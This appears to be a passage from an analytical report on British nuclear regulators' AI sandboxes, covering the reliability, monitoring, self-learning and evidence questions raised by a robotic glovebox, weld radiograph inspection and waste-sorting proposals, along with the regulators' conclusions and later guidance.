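As in inspection, conditions can drift from those in the training data. A worn motor might move the arm slightly less far than the model predicts, and different lighting might make an object harder to recognise. The group wanted operators to define the conditions that the training data cover, monitor whether the system stays within them and watch for drift in its behaviour. They also wanted some of the tests normally done at the factory to be done on site, since a robot that works in a bright test hall may not work in the real glovebox.

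Controlling the surroundings may be easier than making the AI cope with every change. Adelard gives the example of installing extra lights and monitoring the light level. It also warns against relying heavily on software that tries to detect when an input differs from the training data, because such software has many of the same weaknesses as the AI.

The participants recommended locking the algorithm and controlling changes to it. They thought a continuously learning system could be a "non-safety aid" but was unlikely to be justifiable where safety depended on it. One note from the sprint had instead proposed a safety case that would start with a limited claim and grow stronger as the AI improved. A locked model could still improve through tested new versions, as ENIQ proposes for inspection.

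Self-learning is also hard to reconcile with two standard conditions of a nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to control modifications and experiments on existing plant that may affect safety. When an engineer changes a valve, the licensee can assess the change beforehand. A self-learning model may change after every task, and it is unclear whether each update counts as a modification. If it does, the licensee would have to keep assessing changes whose effects nobody can predict. Otherwise, the model could gradually become quite different from the one the licensee approved.

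Licence Condition 24 requires written instructions for operations that may affect safety. An instruction might tell the operator to intervene if the arm approaches a container from the left, because the model does not normally do that. If the model learned a week later that approaching from the left was better, the instruction would be wrong. ONR and the Environment Agency say that self-learning systems "may challenge" the current guidance on such licence conditions and on the matching conditions in environmental permits, but not that the law forbids these systems.

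The 2021 study for ONR had already pointed out that a safety case for a self-updating system would go out of date faster, and that regulators could avoid the problem by not allowing them. Locking the system to prevent updates has little disadvantage in a glovebox if the work changes slowly. The disadvantage would be greater for mixed waste, where the robot keeps encountering new objects.

### Where the reliability question stands

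In its 2026 report on AI characteristics, Adelard still considers it infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. This conclusion is slightly narrower than the pilot's, because an AI could fall short of that standard and still support a modest claim. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) envisages components with a "modest integrity claim on reliability", provided monitors and hard limits can contain their failures.

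The route map grades the relative risk of AI by its autonomy. Systems that inform or advise are low risk, those with limited control are medium, and fully autonomous ones are high. Adelard notes that these are not absolute levels, since bad advice about a critical operation could also be very dangerous. A second grading combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it:

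| Failures of the AI | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The force-feedback glovebox would probably count as limited control, and the autonomous one as fully autonomous. A collision is easy to detect, but a plausible mistake in sorting waste might go unnoticed for months. The operator can improve the grade without improving the AI, by strengthening the containment so that failures have less serious consequences or by adding monitors that detect them sooner.

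Adelard left the frequency of failure out of this grading because it "may be hard to determine". For example, nobody can easily estimate how often a robot will meet something unlike its training data, and further training may change that frequency. Risk normally depends on both frequency and severity, so the grades are more useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for than for calculating the chance of an accident.

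Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods on systems with up to limited control before moving to full autonomy. The force-feedback glovebox would therefore come well before the autonomous one. In 2021 Adelard expected the first phase of research to take one or two years, but in March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of that phase.

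## What the regulators concluded, and what has happened since

The pilot's final report ends with general conclusions about AI on nuclear sites, which ONR and the Environment Agency drew from both applications.

The regulators want operators to state the benefits of AI at the outset and compare it with more traditional techniques. ALARP and BAT call for such a comparison with any technology, but the regulators thought AI's complexity and uncertainty made it more important. In the glovebox, for example, a remotely operated arm with no AI would already take the technician's hands out of the box, so only further improvements, such as fewer collisions, count as benefits of the AI. But if AI clearly reduced doses at a reasonable cost, an operator who kept to manual work might have to explain why.

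The regulators also advise judging the whole system by whether its outputs meet its requirements, and perhaps treating the AI component as a black box. They consider rigorous testing essential but doubt that testing alone can support a reliability claim.

Each way of deploying the AI needs its own hazard analysis. An inspection AI that only advises might make people less alert, while one that decides what to skip can leave a crack unexamined. The regulators want the analysis to include side effects, such as the AI reporting too many positive results.

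On skills, the regulators gave equal weight to AI expertise, operational experience and a culture in which people challenge the system. They expected the AI expertise to come initially from outside the nuclear sector.

### Principles or detailed rules?

ONR and the Environment Agency suggested that principles would work better than prescriptive rules. They noted that participants had chosen four deep-dive topics for each application, and that the two lists were "very different". Rules designed for one application might therefore miss the main problems of the other.

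The lists overlap more than this suggests. Both cover what happens when the model or its surroundings change, and how people work with the AI. The main differences are that the glovebox list includes numerical claims and the design of the wider system, while the inspection list includes phased deployment and competence. The regulators noted common themes across the workshops. In the second sandbox, the two applications had identical lists: the requirements for the AI, whether it meets them, later monitoring and revalidation, and teamwork between people and the AI. Those headings are broad enough to fit almost any use of AI, so they don't show that the applications raised the same problems, but they suggest that a list of topics depends heavily on how the organisers frame the exercise.

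A better argument for principles is that legislation, standards and guidance take time to mature, as ONR pointed out after the second sandbox. Another is that a detection rate suitable for weld inspection doesn't apply to a robot arm.

But flexibility also creates uncertainty. ONR's bid for the second sandbox, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), reported that licensees saw regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to innovation. The risk of delay and wasted effort was holding projects back, even where safety was not the objection. The pilot recommended starting with principles and case studies, and more specific guidance could follow for uses that become common. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning in inspection is already an example.

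### How far the findings reach

Two cases can show that a problem exists, or that a proposed rule doesn't work everywhere, but not how common a problem is. The regulators acknowledged that they had taken a "narrow view" and described the results as useful data points. Neither application involved, for instance, a language model advising control-room staff or an AI controlling a reactor.

The findings are not formal regulatory positions, so licensees can't cite them as proof that ONR would accept a design, and inspectors can't enforce them as rules.

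The deep dives were also meant to decide whether each topic was a "show-stopper", but the final report doesn't give a verdict on each one. It comes closest in the glovebox discussions, where participants argued against giving the AI a failure probability or letting it learn continuously. Both judgements rule out a way of making the safety case, but not the glovebox itself. A company deciding whether to fund a project would probably have found clear verdicts on the eight topics more useful than the general advice.

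### The three-regulator paper

The pilot fed into a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Its main tool is a grid that sorts uses of AI by autonomy and by the significance of a failure:

| Effect of failure on safety or security | AI informs or assists people | AI decides, with a human supervising or not involved |
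|---|---|---|
| Minimal or none | Region 1: more flexibility to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to intervene |
| Potentially significant | Region 3: people can check the output first, and need a robust way to do so | Region 4: people may not have time to check, so the AI must work or sturdier systems must contain its failure |

An inspection AI that advises on a reactor vessel would probably belong in region 3. The autonomous glovebox would be in region 4 if a fault could breach the box, but strong enough containment might move it to region 2.

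It is easy to put an application in the wrong region because its effect on nuclear safety can be indirect. In one of the paper's examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and makes extra demands on its protection systems.

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) agreed with the pilot that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. But they suggested that in a glovebox, the risk of the AI damaging the containment might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose. These positions are compatible if the risk is judged negligible because the glovebox is strong, but harder to reconcile if that judgement depends on the AI rarely making a mistake.

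The three regulators state that the paper does not count as requirements or guidance, and that acceptance by one of them does not bind the others. They think nuclear standards specific to AI are unlikely to be ready soon. Until then, they recommend starting with existing standards, finding the gaps and covering them with other protections.

### The second sandbox

In September 2025, ONR won £261,028 for a second sandbox, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. The grant was about 50% larger than the pilot's and came from the AI Capability Fund of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that encourages regulators to support new technology. The project lasted seven months and had ten partners.

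This time companies brought projects they were already considering, whereas the pilot's expert panel had looked for difficult examples. ONR (2026) said in a freedom of information response that it advertised on LinkedIn and invited everyone who expressed an interest to a launch meeting in October 2025. Four dutyholders supplied proposals: Rolls-Royce Submarines; NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C; Sellafield; and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old nuclear sites. ONR grouped these into two use cases, one on welds and one on waste.

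All of them used models that learn one task from labelled examples and then stay fixed. This made the evidence easier to discuss, but it left out the self-learning systems that had caused difficulties in the pilot.

### Proving that an AI can find weld defects

In the weld proposal, one AI component sorts radiographs into those with and without defects, and a second decides which defects need action. A radiographer reviews every film with a defect that needs action but only samples the films the AI has cleared. ONR estimated that this could save around £20 million for a typical new power station.

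The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence. A model that detects exactly 90% has about a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of finding every defect in a test of 29, so a perfect score on 29 defects is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 90%. With 28 defects the chance would be 5.2%, just over the 5% limit.

However, a good model can easily fail this test. One that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. The operator can allow a miss or two by using more defects:

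| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance that a model with 95% detection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The operator has to set the number of defects before the test, because adding defects until the model passes would overstate its performance. The defects also have to be representative of real ones and absent from the training data. To make the same claim separately for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, the operator needs 29 defects of each type, or 87 in total, and the model must miss none of them.

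Data on real defects may be hard to get, because nuclear manufacturers produce few defective welds. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic images. These may be good enough for training, but they are weaker evidence that a model works, because a model that finds simulated defects may still miss real ones.

The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. That rate matters because the saving depends on radiographers reviewing fewer films.

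### Sorting waste and measuring sludge

One of the waste proposals uses AI to track, on video, how drops of sludge change shape as they fall. Software estimates the sludge's strength from this, and an operator uses the result to decide how far to fill a storage skip. Sellafield has published an estimate that this could save £100 million to £500 million.

The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. ONR gives no confidence level for this target, which is more demanding if nearly every set has to pass than if it describes an average. If the AI characterises two-thirds of drops correctly and its errors are independent, 74% of sets will contain at least two correct results. For 95% of sets to pass, it has to characterise about 86% of drops correctly. The errors may well not be independent, since three drops from the same unusual sludge could lead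 to the same mistake. The developers had not yet created the training data.

The other waste proposal uses AI to identify particular items by sight, which people do now. A separate gamma detector, which does not use AI, then checks the radioactivity of those items. The manual process sends no waste to the wrong category, and the aim is to work faster while matching that record. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items.

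The gamma check can prevent a wrong identification from leading to a wrong disposal. But as described, it covers only the items that the AI finds, not the 20% it misses. If missed items stay with the more radioactive waste, the main effect is probably extra spending and storage space. If they end up with less radioactive waste, the operator has lost the record it wanted to keep. ONR's summary doesn't specify which would happen, so the 80% figure alone is of little use for judging safety.

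### What the second sandbox added

Much of the advice was the same as in the pilot. ONR again wanted operators to compare AI with the alternatives, combine AI expertise with knowledge of the application, and protect against the AI's failures.

The discussion of suppliers was largely new. The pilot had noted that an AI's code might be difficult to access, but ONR now considered the whole contract. A supplier may treat its training data as intellectual property and refuse to share evidence that the safety case needs. It may also update a model in a way that invalidates earlier tests. The dutyholder remains legally accountable in either case, so it needs people who can judge what it is buying. ONR considers these skills limited in the nuclear sector. ONR advises dutyholders to settle these matters early and to track where third-party data and models come from, partly to guard against tampering.

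The second sandbox also gave more attention to the loss of human skills, which the pilot had listed as a hazard. ONR is particularly concerned about cases where a person makes the final decision or has to take over when the AI is unavailable. A radiographer who reads far fewer films may gradually get worse at checking the AI.

Another addition was the balance between false alarms and misses. A more sensitive weld model will usually catch more defects but send more sound welds for review. ONR wants operators to consider this balance when they write the requirements, because if they set only a detection target, a system could meet it by flagging everything.

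ONR was also somewhat more flexible about modifications, accepting that some won't require complete revalidation, provided the operator assesses their impact. It suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence from trials or early operation accumulates. For example, a waste-sorting plant might check every item twice at first. This makes phased deployment more practical, although ONR still doesn't say how much evidence would justify removing a control.

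### "No fundamental reasons"

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding comes closer to an overall answer to the show-stopper question than anything in the pilot, but ONR based it on limited information and did not decide whether the finished systems could meet the requirements.

The proposals were also less demanding than the pilot's autonomous glovebox. ONR noted that in some of them machine learning did not play a significant role in the overall operation, and other steps partly limited the consequences of failure. The finding is therefore good evidence that the regime can accommodate AI backed by other protections, but much weaker evidence that it can accommodate AI that has to work for the plant to be safe.

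In its public announcement, ONR said the project had "demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely". The project was a series of discussions, and the full report supports only the more cautious conclusion that nobody found a fundamental obstacle.

Like the pilot, the second sandbox produced no formal regulatory position. But ONR added a commitment that an independent regulatory team would assess any future application, which partly addresses the concern about inspectors judging ideas they had helped to develop.

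### Money and political support

Government departments had funded both sandboxes through competitions, and ONR admitted that relying on these can prevent it from running a sandbox when the industry needs one. It is considering industry funding, a cheaper exercise that tests an idea early with fewer people, and sandboxes that industry runs itself. Industry had already paid for Adelard's work on the pilot, so industry funding would not be entirely new, but it would make the regulators' independence more important, especially if the companies that paid also chose the topics.

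The sandbox format has gained political support. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, cited the ONR and Environment Agency sandbox as a successful example. It was probably referring to the pilot, since the second project had barely started. The citation shows that the pilot had influenced policy discussions, but not that it had made any AI system quicker or cheaper to approve. The taskforce also recommended a national programme to increase the use of digital technologies, including AI, in the nuclear industry. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, including this one, in March 2026.

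Neither of ONR's AI sandboxes relaxed any law, but the government is planning sandboxes that could. According to its guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), proposed legislation would let it temporarily change or suspend laws while companies test products in the live market.

### The handbook and the new safety principles

ONR planned to finish a handbook on running sandboxes by the end of 2026. No public version had appeared by early December.

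The Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, matter more to operators. ONR (2025) first planned to publish a new edition in summer 2026. In July it instead opened a consultation and moved publication to December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The final edition had not appeared by early December.

The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), addresses AI that helps to write a safety case. It advises the owner of the case to oversee what the AI produces, and to tell readers if the AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. This advice is useful, but it doesn't address the pilot's problem of how to justify an AI that, for example, guides a robot arm.

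In its summary of the main changes, ONR (2026) mentions AI only as a tool used to improve the drafting. It replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", to include devices such as configurable chips, but announces no new expectations for trained models.

The draft's general principles would still apply to AI. Under one of them, a safety case should identify uncertainties and allow for them with appropriate caution. An AI component would raise the same difficulty as in the pilot, whose participants doubted in 2023 that anyone could tell how cautious an AI's output was.

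ONR has changed other guidance too. In June 2026 it updated its advice on safety cases to make them a more practical tool for operators (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). A newer policy on relevant good practice lets inspectors draw on industry and international sources (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026), which could help operators who want to use specialist guidance such as ENIQ's as a benchmark. For machine learning more generally, ONR still expected in April 2026 that each application would need its own framework of evidence in the near term.
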